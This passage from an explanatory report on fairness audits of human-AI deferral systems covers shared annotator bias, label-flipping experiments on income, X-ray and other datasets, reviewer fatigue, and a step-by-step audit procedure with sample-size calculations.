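The researchers then measured where the errors came from, using two definitions of error. When an error meant departing from the consensus, errors varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When it meant a label the annotator later rejected, errors varied a great deal between annotators (1.19) and hardly at all between items (0.05). The figures for annotators are rough because there were only four of them, but the apparent source of the errors depended heavily on what the researchers treated as the truth.

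Like the studies of annotators' demographics, the framework can detect differences between annotators but not a bias they all share. Suppose three annotators rate how offensive two posts are, from 0 to 10.

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post in AAE | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Post in another dialect | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Annotator 3 rates posts 2 points higher than annotator 1, but the ratings can't show whether annotator 3 is too harsh or annotator 1 is too lenient. They also can't show whether the AAE post deserves a 6, or deserves a 3 and all three annotators add 3 points to anything in AAE. Both explanations produce the same ratings, and a thousand more annotators with the same habit wouldn't help to choose between them.

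Only evidence from outside the ratings can show whether the raters share a bias. If the post's author and the friend it was addressed to both confirmed that it was a friendly joke, researchers could score it at 3 and conclude that the shared error on that post was 3 points. With enough posts like this, they could estimate the bias for the dialect as a whole. Chew and colleagues' analysis of shared truth uses the consensus label in place of outside evidence, so it counts a mistake that everyone makes as correct. They acknowledge that annotators may agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training.

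### What biased labels cost

If nobody detects a bias in the labels, a model trained on them can do a lot of harm. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured this by adding bias on purpose. They flipped a growing share of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. In a dataset on income, for example, they relabelled women who earned over $50,000 as earning less. They then trained models on the altered data and tested them on unaltered data.

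The table shows the gap in true positive rates, which is how much more often the model correctly identified positive cases in the advantaged group. Figures are in percentage points.

| Share of positive labels flipped | None | 20% | 80% | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income, men and women | 8 | 21 | 52 | 55 |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 9 | 40 | 48 |
| Skin conditions, light and dark skin | 9 | 16 | 21 | 28 |
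| Employment, white and other people | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| No reoffending (COMPAS), white and Black defendants | 17 | 21 | 21 | 15 |

In the income and X-ray data, the true positive rate for men stayed roughly stable, so the gap widened almost entirely because the rate for women fell. Flipping all of women's positive labels lowered their rate by around 47 points in both datasets. Flipping a fifth of them lowered it by about 13 points in the income data and 8 in the X-ray data. Removing all women from the income training data widened the gap to 21 points, the same as flipping a fifth of their positive labels.

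In the datasets in the last two rows, the gap changed little because the models became worse at finding positive cases in both groups. An auditor who looked only at the gap would miss this decline. Ceccon and colleagues explain that the other facts about a person in those datasets reveal relatively little about race, which makes it harder for a model to apply the bias to one group alone.

The researchers could detect the losses because they had kept the unaltered labels for testing. An organisation with biased labels usually tests its models on those same labels, and this circularity also affects simulated experts.

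Ceccon and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside labels. They compare how well a model separates positive from negative cases in each group, because flipped labels in one group make its cases harder to separate. This should work for haphazard mistakes like the ones they studied. It may well miss a consistent misreading, such as treating every post with a certain dialect word as offensive, because a model can easily learn that rule and separate the mislabelled posts.

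### Testing the whole system

Even a good test of a reviewer can be misleading if it uses the wrong cases. Suppose 5% of posts are hard to judge, and a moderator wrongly removes 5% of the easy harmless posts from both groups. Of the hard harmless posts, the moderator wrongly removes 20% from group A and 50% from group B. On a random sample, the moderator's false positive rates are 5.75% and 7.25%, a gap of 1.5 points that most audits would overlook. If the filter defers only the hard posts, the gap on the posts the moderator actually reviews is 30 points.

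The test has to use the cases the system defers, in the queue where reviewers normally see them, because the galaxy experiment suggests that the mix of cases affects people's judgement. It also has to cover the final decisions on all cases, including those the model decided itself, because a fair reviewer can still leave a gap between groups, or even widen it.

Past reviews can't simply replace such a test. If fraud analysts have reviewed only the hardest purchases, researchers can train a model to predict the analysts' decisions on the rest, but Leitão and colleagues warn that the predictions may fail on purchases unlike the reviewed ones. A company also can't properly update a learning-to-defer system using only records from daily operation, because the cases the model handled have no human decision. And whenever engineers change the model or its cut-offs, the reviewers get a different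 set of cases, which makes an earlier audit less relevant.

Comparing reviewers with one another requires even more data. Some methods for choosing among several experts need every expert's decision on every training example. As Leitão and colleagues note, having every member of a team review every deferred case divides the team's capacity by its size, so a team of ten would review a tenth as many purchases. Having two people review a small random sample is much more practical.

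Reviewers' accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

This could produce a gap between groups even if the radiologists aren't prejudiced. If 80% of group A's scans are read early and 80% of group B's are read late, the false positive rates will be about 19.5% for A and 26% for B. An auditor who ignored the time of day would blame the radiologists for a scheduling problem.

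Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks the expert's recent accuracy and defers less when it drops. In a simulation with the Davidson tweets and an expert who got steadily worse, the system raised accuracy from 90.7% to about 92%. They also replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled photographs, and accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points compared with ordinary learning to defer. With only 200 answers per person, they couldn't tell whether the smallest gain was real.

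These results are about accuracy. The simulated moderator's chance of being right depended on the time, not the tweet, so the simulation couldn't show whether fatigue affects some groups more than others. A tired moderator might well fall back on stereotypes, but testing that would require real moderators.

Mou and colleagues also point out that the system gets feedback on an expert's accuracy only from deferred cases, a limitation that matters for any audit. If the system stops deferring to someone who is tired, it has no data to show when that person recovers. They suggest deferring an occasional case to find out. A company could use the same method to keep checking a reviewer whom it had stopped trusting with one group's cases.

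### A procedure for an organisation

An organisation that defers cases to people could test them as follows:

1. Decide in advance which groups to compare and which error matters most, such as removing harmless posts.
2. Assign deferred cases at random among reviewers with similar qualifications, and record who decided each case and when.
3. Draw a random sample of deferred cases from each group, plus a sample of the cases the model kept.
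4. Get correct answers from outside the review team. For posts, this could mean people who know the dialect and don't see the original decision. For loans, it could mean approving a small random share of applications that the lender would normally reject, if the lender can afford the losses.
5. Calculate each group's error rates for the model alone, for the reviewers on deferred cases and for the final decisions. Report the rates as well as the gaps.
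6. Add matched cases to the ordinary queue where it is possible to write convincing ones.
7. Break the results down by reviewer and time of day, and repeat the test after any major change to the model, the cut-offs or the staff.

The sample in the third step needs to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number of harmless cases needed from each group is about

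7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ 0.05²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' false positive rates.

| False positive rates | Harmless deferred cases needed per group |
| --- | --- |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 30% and 35% | about 1,370 |

If half of the deferred posts are harmless and the rates are 10% and 15%, the organisation needs correct answers for nearly 1,400 deferred posts from each group. It may need more if only a few reviewers decided them, since one unusually harsh reviewer could distort the result.

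Testing each reviewer to the same standard is rarely realistic, because a team of 20 would need about 55,000 labelled posts. If each reviewer judges 100 harmless posts per group and error rates are around 10%, a gap of up to about 8 percentage points between groups could easily be due to chance. Even if all 20 reviewers were perfectly fair, about one would typically exceed that limit by chance, so the organisation should collect more of a reviewer's decisions before accusing them of bias.
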